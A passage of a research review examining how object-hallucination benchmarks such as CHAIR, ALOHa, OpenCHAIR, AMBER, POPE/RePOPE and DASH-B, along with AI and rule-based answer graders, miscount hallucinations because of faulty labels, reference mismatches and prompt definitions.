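They also classed 69 of 71 false positives in captions from six models as true hallucinations, and the other 2 as confusions with a similar-looking object. This seems to support the counts, but their tally has no category for objects that are in the photo but missing from the labels, which would matter most here.

THRONE relies on COCO's annotators having labelled nearly every category present in an image, and Kaul and colleagues cite a figure of about 99%. The audit of Qwen3-VL-8B suggests that labels are missing somewhat more often for the objects a detailed caption mentions, even with the human captions added to the record. Kaul and colleagues also ran THRONE on Objects365, a photo collection with a longer list of categories. For the best model, the share of mentioned categories confirmed by the labels fell from 86.8% to 58.3%. Models may be worse at recognizing the additional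 categories, or annotators may have missed more of them, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations. The models ranked much the same on both collections, with a correlation of 0.90 after one outlier was excluded.

### Open vocabularies

Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, drop the fixed list of categories. Their measure works in three stages:

1. A language model lists the visible objects in the caption and in the human reference captions, with their attributes. An object detector, a program that finds and names objects in images, adds what it sees in the photo.
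2. The lists then go through some adjustments in the caption's favor. A reference to a "white shirt" also supports a plain "shirt", "a fork or knife" needs only one of the two, and an object that the caption calls merely possible doesn't count against it.
3. A second model turns each object name into a vector, and an algorithm pairs the caption's objects with reference objects so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Each object's score $s(c)$ is its similarity to its partner.

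The score for the caption is that of its worst object:

$$\text{ALOHa} = \min_{c}\, s(c)$$

Against a reference to a dog, "wolf" therefore loses less than "potato".

Petryk and colleagues report that, in captions known to contain a hallucination, ALOHa correctly identifies a hallucinated object more often than CHAIR does, by 13.6 percentage points on one test set and 30.8 on another. On the first, 400 COCO captions labelled by experts, the share rose from 6.7% with CHAIR to 20.3% with ALOHa. Both numbers are low partly because the set includes wrong verbs and relations, which neither measure covers. The larger gain, from 14.4% to 45.2%, comes from a set with many objects outside COCO's categories, where the researchers inserted errors by swapping one object for a similar one. CHAIR did better, at 79% to ALOHa's 40%, on an older set that swaps COCO objects for one another, so every error falls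 within CHAIR's fixed vocabulary.

ALOHa still needs references that cover the photo. If neither the caption writers nor the detector had noticed the half-hidden bicycle from the beginning of this report, ALOHa would still wrongly flag it, because it could only pair the bicycle with something dissimilar. Similarity scores can also hide errors. In one of the paper's examples, a hallucinated electric guitar gets a high score because the reference mentions an acoustic one.

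Ben-Kish and colleagues built the OpenCHAIR benchmark by producing the reference captions before the images. A language model wrote captions with unusual objects, and an image generator drew them. After removing about 3% of the pairs by hand, they had roughly 5,000 images with some 2,400 types of object, 30 times as many as CHAIR covers. The captioning model being tested describes each image, and a language model decides whether each object in the description would appear in an image with the original caption. Synthetic images also reduce the risk that models saw the test images during training, as Chen and colleagues mention in their survey.

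Ben-Kish and colleagues checked more than 400 verdicts by hand for each benchmark. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on real objects and the accuracy on hallucinated objects, because real objects are far more common. OpenCHAIR's balanced accuracy was between 0.93 and 0.95 for four captioning models, and CHAIR's was between 0.77 and 0.90.

The weak point is the image generator, which has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. If the prompt describes a green emerald on a rock in a cave, a model that correctly describes something else in the picture may be flagged for hallucinating. Ben-Kish and colleagues acknowledge this problem. More detailed captions would make it worse, and the four models they compared are older than the current ones, which write 300-word descriptions.

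The version of OpenCHAIR that *AdaIAT* (2026) describes deals with this by allowing a third verdict. The language model can call an object real, hallucinated or uncertain, and the rate leaves out the uncertain ones:

$$C_O = \frac{\text{hallucinated}}{\text{hallucinated} + \text{real}}$$

A caption with six real objects, one hallucinated object and three uncertain ones has a hallucination rate of 1/7, or 14%, if the uncertain objects are left out. If they counted as hallucinations, the rate would be 40%. Leaving them out avoids counting many real objects as hallucinations, but the rate is accurate only if the uncertain objects are real about as often as the rest. If a model invents mostly obscure background details, the rate will be too low.

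Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025) go further in *OVFact* by doing without a written record of what each image contains. They check long captions with tools that try to locate each described object in the image itself, and they report better agreement with human judgments than earlier measures achieve. A real object is no longer counted as a hallucination because an annotator left it out, but it can still be miscounted if the tools fail to find it.

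### A fuller list and a score for coverage

AMBER checks captions against a fixed vocabulary, as earlier work did, but uses its own set of 1,004 images with fuller object lists. In addition to a CHAIR score per object and a hallucination rate per caption, it reports coverage, the share of listed objects that a caption mentions, so a model can no longer improve its overall result just by saying less.

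In Wang and Lai's runs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B have almost the same CHAIR score on AMBER, 7.7% and 7.6%, but Qwen3-VL-8B mentions 74.5% of the listed objects and LLaVA-1.5-7B only 51.7%. Qwen's captions also contain a hallucination more often, in 60.1% of cases against 36.0% for LLaVA's. Someone who saw only the per-caption rates would conclude that Qwen, the newer model, was much worse, even though it names far more of what is in the photo with almost the same rate of error per object.

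Even fuller lists don't seem to remove the false alarms. On 744 AMBER images, the official script counted 715 hallucinations for Qwen3-VL-8B, nearly one per image. On 500 of the same images, two passes of the AI judge agreed on only 159 absent objects within AMBER's vocabulary, about one per three images. The comparison is rough because the judge checked nouns, while the script counts objects by its own rules. The 159 also exclude every noun on which the passes disagreed or the judge was unsure.

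## What happens when yes/no questions inherit faulty image labels?

Faulty labels can put the wrong model in first place. On POPE, a test that asks models whether an object is in a photo, correcting the labels moved one model from 1st to 10th of 17 and another from 12th to 2nd.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced POPE, which uses yes/no questions, in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, partly because CHAIR's results depended on the wording of the caption prompt. For LLaVA, an early open model, CHAIR's per-object hallucination rate rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when they asked for a brief description instead of a short caption. Yes/no questions also avoid the errors a script can make when it processes captions.

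POPE uses 500 COCO photos and asks six questions about each, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three questions concern objects that COCO's annotators labelled, so the official answer is yes. The other three concern categories without a label in that photo, and there the official answer is no. POPE has three versions, called splits, which choose the unlabelled categories differently:

- The random split picks any of them.
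- The popular split picks the ones that appear most often in the whole collection.
- The adversarial split picks the ones that most often appear together with the objects labelled in the photo. A snowboarding scene may lead to a question about skis.

All three splits share the same 1,500 "yes" questions, and each has its own 1,500 "no" questions.

A model can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a "yes" where the official answer is no, which is the kind of hallucination POPE looks for. A miss is a "no" where the official answer is yes. POPE's main score, F1, gives both the same weight:

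$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + M}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct "yes" answers, $FP$ is the number of false positives, and $M$ is the number of misses. A model that always answers "yes" scores 66.7%, while one that always answers "no" scores 0.

LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% to 99% of the questions, depending on the split, which weakens one of the arguments for POPE. Li and colleagues put the questions to LLaVA in four different wordings and took the small variation in F1, from 66.7% to 68.7%, as a sign that POPE is stable. But a model that says yes to nearly everything would get nearly the same F1 with any wording.

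The same paper contains an early sign that the choice of labels affects scores. Li and colleagues also built a version of POPE with labels from SEEM, a program that outlines and names objects in images. On the adversarial split, another early model, MiniGPT-4, fell from 71.4% with the human labels to 62.7% with SEEM's. That drop moved it from ahead of LLaVA to behind it, even though LLaVA still answered yes to 99% of the questions.

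### Likely objects are more often really there

Adversarial sampling makes POPE harder because models tend to invent objects that usually go with what they see. But such objects often really are in the photo, so if one has no label, there is a fair chance that the annotators overlooked it. Suppose an object appears in a share $\pi$ of photos of a certain kind, and annotators overlook it in a share $m$ of the photos that contain it. Among the photos without a label for it, the share that contain it anyway is

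$$\frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)}$$

If annotators overlook 5% of both common and rare objects, an object that appears in 2% of photos is present in only 0.1% of the photos not labelled as containing it. For an object that appears in 30% of photos, the figure is 2.1%, about twenty times as high.

Neuhaus and Hein found a similar pattern when they rechecked POPE. Two people examined all 500 photos and agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question.

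| Questions | Official answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all splits | Yes | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Random split | No | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Popular split | No | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Adversarial split | No | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| All three splits together | No | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Nearly one in ten "no" answers on the adversarial split is wrong or ambiguous, compared with fewer than one in fifty on the random split. The popular split has slightly more clear omissions than the adversarial one, probably because its questions are also about objects likely to be in the image.

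In POPE, the "yes" labels are wrong much more often than the "no" labels. About 139 of the 1,500 "yes" questions concern an object that isn't in the photo, often because the annotators mistook something similar for it, such as a scooter for a motorcycle. Missing labels make only about 5 "no" answers wrong on the random split, 39 on the popular split and 33 on the adversarial split. Most of the clear errors therefore come from labels for absent objects rather than from incomplete labelling.

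COCO as a whole could still have many missing labels, because POPE's questions cover only three of the more than 70 categories without a label in each photo. If 0.3% of all those unlabeled categories were really present, about one category label would be missing for every four photos, though this estimate rests on only five questions. Penquitt and colleagues found far more missing objects than wrong categories in COCO, but they counted individual objects, whereas POPE's questions are only about whether a photo contains any object of a given category.

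In a separate review for *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked samples from six hallucination benchmarks by hand and judged 16% of the POPE items invalid. That is close to the 14.5% of POPE items that Neuhaus and Hein found wrong or ambiguous.

### Wrong "yes" labels favor models that say yes

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, dropped the ambiguous questions and called the result RePOPE. They then scored 17 open models on both versions. The table shows five of the models, with counts averaged over the three splits.

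| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | False positives, POPE → RePOPE | Misses, POPE → RePOPE | F1, POPE → RePOPE | Rank, POPE → RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 217 → 215 | 98 → 12 | 90.1% → 91.3% | 1 → 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 86 → 84 | 206 → 56 | 89.9% → 94.2% | 3 → 1 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 58.3% | 311 → 319 | 61 → 3 | 88.8% → 88.2% | 11 → 17 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 64 → 60 | 254 → 78 | 88.7% → 94.1% | 12 → 2 |
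| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 40 → 44 | 305 → 117 | 87.4% → 92.9% | 14 → 4 |

On the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B and InternVL2.5-78B make almost the same number of errors, 315 and 318. The 26B model's errors are mostly false positives, and nearly as many remain after the labels are corrected. The 78B model's errors are mostly misses, and more than two thirds of those disappear.

Suppose a question asks whether a photo shows a motorcycle, and COCO has labelled a scooter in it as one. A model that correctly answers "no" is scored as a miss, while a model that wrongly answers "yes" gets credit and its fabrication goes uncounted. On the random split, correcting the labels raised the 26B model's false positives from 60 to 111. Only questions relabelled from "yes" to "no" can add false positives, so the model must have said yes to at least 51 of the 139 absent objects. The 78B model has 33 false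 positives in total after the correction, so it said yes to at most 33 of those objects.

Some of the 78B model's improvement comes from dropping ambiguous questions. Its misses on the random split fell by 185, and at least 67 of those were on ambiguous questions rather than wrongly labelled ones. If the two labellers had accepted more borderline objects as present, the model would have improved less.

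The original labels also limited how well a truthful model could score. Even if it answered every clear question correctly and matched the official answer to every ambiguous one, its F1 on the random split would be only 95.0%. The best of the 17 models already scored 94.7%.

Across all 17 models, the correlation between the two rankings by average F1 is almost exactly zero. The original scores were close together, from 85.7% to 90.1%, so modest changes were enough to reorder them. The rankings agree much better on the adversarial split, where the correlation is about 0.7, than on the random split (0.3) or the popular one (0.1). The adversarial split has the most faulty "no" questions, but models also make many real false positives there, and these already counted against models that say yes too easily.

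Neuhaus and Hein found that the models stay in much the same order when ranked only by false positives or only by correct "yes" answers. The order changes mainly when they are ranked by the combined score. The original false-positive counts, 64 for the 78B model and 217 for the 26B model, were therefore enough to show which of the two invents fewer objects.

### Why false positives doubled on the easiest split

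On the random split, the correction roughly doubled most models' false positives. Ovis2-8B's count, for example, rose from 22 to 45. On the popular split its count barely changed, from 74 to 73, and on the adversarial split it fell from 132 to 114.

The correction changes the answers to the same 139 questions from "yes" to "no" on every split. Ovis2-8B had said yes to at least 23 of them, which added at least 23 false positives. On the random split, only about 24 "no" labels were wrong or ambiguous, so the correction could remove few false positives. The adversarial split had about 142 such labels. Ovis2-8B's false positives on that split fell by 18 despite the additions, so the correction must have removed at least 41 of the original 132. At least 31% of the hallucinations originally counted against it there therefore involved objects that were present or whose presence was disputable.

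A direct check of another model found a higher share. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) examined all 137 cases in which PaliGemma, a small open model, said yes and POPE's official answer was no. The object was in the photo in 35 cases, and another 31 were ambiguous. Counting only the 71 confirmed hallucinations lowers PaliGemma's rate over the 4,500 "no" questions from 3.0% to about 1.6%.

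### Harder questions with checked labels

Because POPE had become too easy and its labels too unreliable to show further progress, Augustin and colleagues built a harder benchmark called DASH-B. They used a language model to describe scenes that might lead a model to report an object that isn't there. They also generated images and adjusted them until the model reported the object but an object detector did not detect it. They then searched a web collection of billions of images for real photos resembling these scenes and kept those that had the same effect. PaliGemma, for instance, reported leopards in photos of beads and sausages in photos of baobab trees.

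All the photos in DASH-B labeled as lacking the object also misled two newer models. Choosing photos this way can fill a benchmark with bad labels, as Guo found for ImageNet-Hard, because a photo is more likely to contain an object if several models detect it. In a sample of 3,800 photos from the automatic search, 5.2% did contain the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous. For DASH-B, two people therefore had to agree that the object was absent. This left 1,341 photos covering 70 kinds of object, and Augustin and colleagues added a similar number that do contain the object.

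The models did much worse on these photos. PaliGemma2-3B correctly answered "no" to 97.3% of POPE's "no" questions but only 40.9% of DASH-B's. LLaVA-OneVision fell less, from 95.8% to 60.1%, so the two models' ranking reversed. The low percentages don't measure how often these models hallucinate on ordinary photos, because DASH-B consists of photos chosen to mislead.

The two benchmarks can also give opposite results on whether training helps. After Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on other photos from their search, its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0% on DASH-B but fell from 87.2% to 86.4% on POPE. POPE's wrong "yes" labels count against a model that becomes more careful, so this small drop is weak evidence that the training did harm.

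*PVFH-Bench*, by Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), also uses COCO photos but doesn't rely on their labels. For each of 258 photos, the AI model Qwen3.5-Plus named one clearly visible object and a similar-looking object that wasn't there, such as a newspaper and a magazine. Some of the benchmark's questions are about whether each object is in the photo. Others assume the absent object is there, such as whether the magazine is in the upper or lower half.

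Wang and colleagues then audited a sample by hand and found that 41 of 43 labels for present objects were valid (95.3%), as were 113 of 114 labels for absent ones (99.1%). The labels for present objects seem less reliable, as in POPE, but the sample is small. With two errors in 43, the true error rate could be as high as about 15%, so the audit doesn't establish that these labels are better than POPE's.

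The benchmark's main result doesn't depend on such small differences. Average accuracy across the models and settings tested was 77.8% when the question asked whether the similar-looking object was there, and 43.5% when the question assumed it was. Both questions rely on the same label, so a few wrong labels can't explain the 34-point gap.

Qwen3.5-Plus's score of 100% on the questions about visible objects, with its reasoning mode on, is more doubtful. The model had chosen those objects itself, and its perfect score must include agreement with the two labels that the audit rejected. Wang and colleagues had another company's model regrade the answers that models gave without reasoning, and Qwen3.5-Plus still came first. This is a useful check on the grading, but it did not change the labels.

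### Answers that depend on the form of the question

Correct labels don't remove a model's tendency to answer yes or no regardless of what the photo shows. Yan and colleagues used methods from psychological testing to measure this tendency in 20 versions of nine older models. Two runs of POPE gave almost identical scores, with a correlation of 0.9996. When the team rewrote the questions in negative form, which flipped every correct answer, the new scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with the originals. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0% because it answered "no" to nearly all the rewritten questions.

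That low correlation probably exaggerates the problem. "No" is an ambiguous reply to a question like "Is there no dog in the image?", and some models may handle negation badly. Yan and colleagues' own open-question benchmark, HQH, scored 0.99 on the same measure, but they had only rephrased its questions with synonyms, which is an easier test to pass.

Yan and colleagues also found that POPE scores correlate strongly, at 0.96, with human judgments of the same models' answers. Their models ranged from little better than guessing to fairly accurate, and label errors rarely reverse such large differences. The finding is therefore compatible with the reshuffled ranking in RePOPE, where Neuhaus and Hein's models were within five points of one another.

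Even a one-word answer can be misread. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) examined a shortcut that compares a model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" as its next word. Models store several versions of each word, with and without a capital letter or a preceding space, and the shortcut compared two versions that LLaVA-1.5-7B never produced in 9,000 answers. On the adversarial split, the shortcut misread 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as "yes", which lowered the model's measured F1 from 82.2% to 76.1%.

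This 6.1-point difference is larger than the improvements reported in five of six recent papers on reducing hallucinations for the same model and split. None of the six states how the answers were read, so readers can't tell whether the shortcut affected the results. Their scores for the unmodified model ranged from 73.5% to 82.1%, a wide enough range that F1 scores should not be compared across papers.

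### POPE in 2026

Some researchers have adopted the corrected labels. *Mask What Matters* (2026), which presents a method for reducing hallucinations, uses RePOPE for the COCO part of its evaluation. But the original POPE remains in use. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) uses the official benchmark, and *ESC* (2026) describes the original set of 9,000 questions. Jayakumar and Thilak used the original labels in October 2026, and *Beyond Logits* (2026) described the original design in November.

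Smaller samples have the same problem. *RelCheck* (2026) uses 500 questions per split. If the official answer is "yes" for half of them and the usual share of those labels is wrong, a false answer would be scored as correct on about 23 questions per split. That is nearly 5 points of accuracy, enough to hide a modest improvement or falsely suggest one.

A model trained on COCO's labels can also learn the annotators' habits, including their mistakes, and its answers would be marked correct on POPE when it repeats them. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a model on about 160,000 yes/no questions made from COCO's labels, tests it on POPE's popular split and treats higher accuracy as fewer hallucinations. Rescoring that model's answers with RePOPE's corrected labels would help to separate a drop in hallucinations from learned annotator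 habits. This would take no new model runs because RePOPE keeps the same photos and questions.

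## When is a correct answer graded as a hallucination because it differs from the reference?

Whether a correct answer is graded as a hallucination depends mostly on how the grader treats information the reference leaves out. Valjakka and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judge 900 model answers, 499 of which a human annotator had found free of factual errors. GPT-5.4 labeled 381 of those 499 answers as hallucinations when instructed to flag anything the short reference answer didn't support, and 76 when instructed to flag only contradictions and false details.

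Older studies of grading are mostly about accuracy. Their graders accept or reject an answer without checking whether a rejected answer makes a false claim. If an evaluation counts every rejected answer as a hallucination, it wrongly includes each correct answer that the grader rejects.

### Five ways to compare an answer with a reference

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a stored reference, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. This worked passably for systems that copied short phrases from documents, but it fails when a model replies in sentences. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the example "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", which exact match rejects because the reference is "1995".

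Containment accepts any answer that includes the reference word for word. This resolves the Michael Jordan case, but it still rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, describe a question about a video game's release with the reference "8 September 2010". An answer that gives the date as "September 8, 2010" fails.

ROUGE-L gives partial credit for shared words. It looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $l$ words, the answer $n$ and the reference $m$, then

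$$P = \frac{l}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{l}{m}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2l}{n+m}$$

Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris". The texts share one word, so their overlap score is 2/(6+1), or 0.29. Several papers on hallucination detectors label an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3 or 0.5, so this correct answer would be labeled as hallucinated at either threshold. An answer of more than five words cannot reach 0.3 against a one-word reference, however accurate it is.

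An entailment grader checks whether the answer follows from the reference, using a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It can recognize a paraphrase, but it can't accept extra information. If the question is what color a clear sky is and the reference is "Blue", then "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" fails because the reference doesn't specify a shade. Even a full-sentence answer that repeats the question goes beyond a one-word reference. The entailment model that Valjakka and colleagues tested, with a cut-off of 0.5, flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers.

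An AI judge processes the question, the reference and the answer together and can also use information from its training. It can handle dates, paraphrases and full sentences, but it may still mark a correct answer wrong if the answer looks nothing like the reference. Asked what Beijing used to be called, one system answered "Jicheng", a historical name of the city. The reference was "Peking", and according to Kamalloo and colleagues, the automatic graders of the time didn't mark the answer as correct.

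### Why a correct answer doesn't match

Kamalloo and colleagues categorized 493 answers that people had accepted but exact match had rejected. About half (50.3%) meant the same as the reference in different words, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". A grader that recognizes equivalent wording can mark most of these correct without any change to the reference.

A grader that reads answers more carefully helps less when a question has several valid answers. Of the 493 answers, 20.6% came from questions that ask for a list, an example or more than one fact. One such question asks for an example of a government monopoly in the United States. The Postal Service is a good answer, but it wasn't among the references, so a grader has to know or find out that it qualifies. The language model InstructGPT, acting as judge, accepted 344 of the 493 answers but still did poorly on those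 from questions with several valid answers.

Another 15% differed from the reference in their level of detail. For example, "1960" and "July 4, 1960" are both correct answers to when the 50th star was added to the American flag. How precise an answer has to be is partly a convention. Wang and colleagues' graders were instructed to accept "Canada" as the place where *Oak Island* was filmed, unless the question asked for something more specific. Stricter graders would report lower accuracy for the same answers.

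Most of the rest, about 14%, involved an ambiguous question or a reference that was itself wrong.

This count has no separate category for answers that add true information to the reference. In about a tenth of the cases, the answer contained the reference word for word inside a longer explanation. However, Kamalloo and colleagues looked only at the part of a long answer that addressed the question. The rest of the answer strongly affects the verdict of an entailment grader or a strict AI judge.

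### What happened when people regraded the answers

The 493 answers came from a comparison of 12 systems on 301 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches with short reference answers. Two graders, who could search the web, judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third person settled those cases.

The table shows four of the systems. InstructGPT answered from memory, once with only the question in its prompt and once with 64 sample questions and answers added. EMDR² and DPR search Wikipedia and give short answers. The AI judge is also InstructGPT. The last column, calculated from the scores, is the share of the answers rejected by exact match that people accepted.

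| System | Exact match | Human grading | AI judge | Rejected answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6% | 71.4% | 77.1% | 67% |
| InstructGPT, with samples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 67.8% | 63% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 68.4% | 43% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 55.1% | 24% |

Exact match ranked the two versions of InstructGPT in the last two places out of 12, while human grading ranked the version with samples first and the other joint fourth. With only 301 questions, the top version's lead of 2.7 points could be chance, but its rise from 11th place is far too large for that. The samples nearly tripled InstructGPT's exact-match score but raised its human-graded score by only 4.4 points, presumably because they led it to answer briefly.

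References that allow more variation would have prevented some of this. Kamalloo and colleagues also used an older set of 444 questions whose references are search patterns, each covering many ways of writing the answer. Pattern matching ranked the systems much as people did, except for the order of the two InstructGPT versions, but it still underestimated accuracy by about 10 points on average.

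Wang and colleagues regraded many more answers, using five systems and 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. These counts exclude questions whose answers change over time and questions with unusable references. For word matching, they checked whether answers from DPR+FiD, which gives very short answers, exactly matched a reference, and whether answers from the other four systems contained one. The table gives the results on Natural Questions, with ranks in brackets and GPT-3.5 as the AI judge.

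| System | Word matching | Human grading | AI judge | Correct answers the AI judge rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 65.4% (1) | 79.9% (1) | 54.1% (5) | 35% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8% (2) | 78.8% (2) | 66.2% (2) | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9% (4) | 73.0% (3) | 63.0% (3) | 19% |
| DPR+FiD | 59.2% (3) | 68.9% (4) | 67.3% (1) | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7% (5) | 65.5% (5) | 58.8% (4) | 17% |

Word matching was too low by 10 to 17 points, but it got only one pair of neighbors in the wrong order. On TriviaQA it ranked all five correctly. (Another table in the same paper puts GPT-3.5 third on Natural Questions under human grading, with 70.3%. That figure doesn't fit the error rates that Wang and colleagues report for their graders, whereas 65.5% does.)

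The AI judge distorted the ranking more than word matching did. It ranked Bing Chat last, although people rated it best, and ranked DPR+FiD first, because it marked more than a third of Bing Chat's correct answers wrong and almost none of DPR+FiD's (last column). Bing Chat's answers averaged about 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), ten times as many as DPR+FiD's. Across all the systems, the judge's verdicts were right 90% of the time for answers of up to 35 tokens and 40% for the longest ones.

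When Wang and colleagues asked the judge to reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 69.5% to 80.4% on Bing Chat's long answers but fell from 93.6% to 90.2% on DPR+FiD's answers. Telling the judge to ignore background information made it slightly less accurate on long answers.

A model's answer can be correctly marked wrong even if the model didn't make anything up. Wang and colleagues classified the wrong answers, first with ChatGPT-4 and then by hand. For Bing Chat, 9.5% of all answers contained inaccurate information, and another 7.6% were only incomplete. Counting every wrong answer as a hallucination would give a rate of about 20%, roughly twice the share of answers with inaccurate information.

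### Two definitions for the same judge

Today's AI judges are far better at interpreting text than GPT-3.5 was, but Valjakka and colleagues found that their verdicts depend heavily on how the prompt defines a hallucination. They drew 300 questions about equally from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question.

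One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and these labels serve as the standard. A second annotator labelled 300 of the same answers, and the two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.808, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Seven AI judges then labelled the same answers under two main prompts. The strict prompt uses the faithfulness criterion from the beginning of this report and forbids outside knowledge. The factual prompt asks whether the answer is factually correct and states that information missing from the reference does not contradict it. The table combines the results for the three answering models, with strict-prompt results before each arrow and factual-prompt results after it.

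| Judge | False alarms among 499 correct answers | Missed fabrications among 401 hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% → 15% | 1% → 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% → 12% | 4% → 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 34% → 13% | 12% → 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% → 11% | 11% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% → 19% | 12% → 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36% → 10% | 15% → 34% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% → 5% | 27% → 65% |

The strict prompt caused more false alarms with every judge. With GPT-5.4, it produced a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 45% according to the annotator. The factual prompt brought the rate down to 48%.

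GPT-5.4 may have followed the strict prompt more literally than the other judges. That prompt counts a true addition as a hallucination, so a judge that flags one is following instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged far fewer correct answers, possibly because it read the instruction more loosely. Valjakka and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they have no human labels under the strict definition to show which judge applied it better. The false alarms they report are errors only if the goal is to measure factual correctness.

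Unlike the strict prompt, the factual prompt also included a series of yes/no questions for the judge to work through. To separate the effect of the questions from that of the definition, the researchers wrote a long and a short version of each prompt and tested all four with GPT-5-mini. Switching from the strict to the factual definition in the short prompt reduced false alarms from 266 to 60. Adding the questions to the short factual prompt reduced them only to 56, and adding similar questions to the short strict prompt increased them to 317. An even longer factual prompt, tested with all seven judges, brought no consistent improvement.

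To test whether additions caused the false alarms, Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from a sample of answers and graded them again under the strict prompt. The share of correct answers flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Additions therefore account for more than half of the false alarms in that sample, but the rest must have some other cause, such as a difference in wording.

Every judge missed more fabrications with the factual prompt than with the strict one. Under the strict definition, a judge can flag a made-up founding date just because the reference lacks it. Under the factual definition, the judge has to know that the date is wrong, and these judges had no search tool in the test. The two strongest judges still made fewer errors overall. GPT-5.4 missed 43 more fabrications but raised 305 fewer false alarms, and Claude Opus 4.7's increase in missed fabrications was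 about half the size of its reduction in false alarms.

Long answers remain a problem even with the factual prompt. The three judges that agreed best with the annotator contradicted the annotator's label on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Annotator error may explain part of this increase, since a person also has more claims to check in a longer answer. Length limits cut off 258 of the 900 answers mid-text, and agreement on these was even lower, including between the two people.

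The strict prompt also distorted comparisons between the answering models. By the human labels, Gemma hallucinated in 38.0% of its answers, Llama in 44.7% and Mistral in 51.0%. GPT-5.4 with the strict prompt ranked them in the same order but gave rates of 79.3%, 81.0% and 99.0%. The gap between Gemma and Llama shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 1.7, while the gap between Llama and Mistral grew from 6.3 to 18.0. The judge accepted three of Mistral's 147 correct answers.

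### False answers that pass

Checking whether an answer contains the reference can also let a wrong answer pass. To adapt an example from Wang and colleagues, "Ernest Hemingway, a friend of F. Scott Fitzgerald" passes as an answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby* because it contains Fitzgerald's name. Such cases were rare in their data. On Natural Questions, word matching accepted about 4% of the answers that people had rejected, but rejected 20% of those they had accepted.

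However, that 4% excludes errors in explanations. The human graders were told to judge only the direct answer and ignore whether any accompanying explanation was correct, so they would have accepted "Paris, founded in 1887", as containment does. The accuracies of 70% or 80% in the table above therefore measure how often a system got the main point right, and some of the answers counted as correct may contain false details.

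In some fields the details matter as much as the main point. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in detecting hallucinations in Arabic, part of which concerns Islamic knowledge. An answer there can be right about the main question but give the wrong verse number or attribute a quotation to the wrong source. A grader that checks only the core answer would miss both errors.

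ROUGE-L accepts false answers that share most of their words with the reference. Against "8 September 2010", the answer "8 September 2011" shares two of three words and scores 0.67, which passes at either of the usual thresholds. Lowering the threshold to let longer correct answers through makes this worse. Valjakka and colleagues chose the thresholds that agreed best with their human labels, and these were between 0.03 and 0.10 in every round of testing. At 0.07, an answer of up to 27 words passes if it contains a one-word reference. False alarms fell to 13%, but ROUGE-L missed 49% of the hallucinated answers.

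AI judges can mistakenly accept an answer because it is confident and detailed. Kamalloo and colleagues examined 86 answers that InstructGPT had given when prompted without samples and that people had rejected. They found that 47 contained claims they couldn't trace to any source. InstructGPT as judge accepted 30 answers of this kind, and GPT-4 accepted 9. One such answer named Jack Nicholson as the winner of the Oscar for best actor in 1975. Kamalloo and colleagues count this as false because he won in 1976, but he won for a film released in 1975, so the answer is correct if the question refers to the year of the film rather than the year of the ceremony.

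These missed fabrications reversed a ranking. People scored InstructGPT 4.4 points higher with samples than without, but the InstructGPT judge scored the wordier version without samples 9.3 points higher. A bias toward its own writing can't explain the reversal, because the same model wrote both sets of answers.

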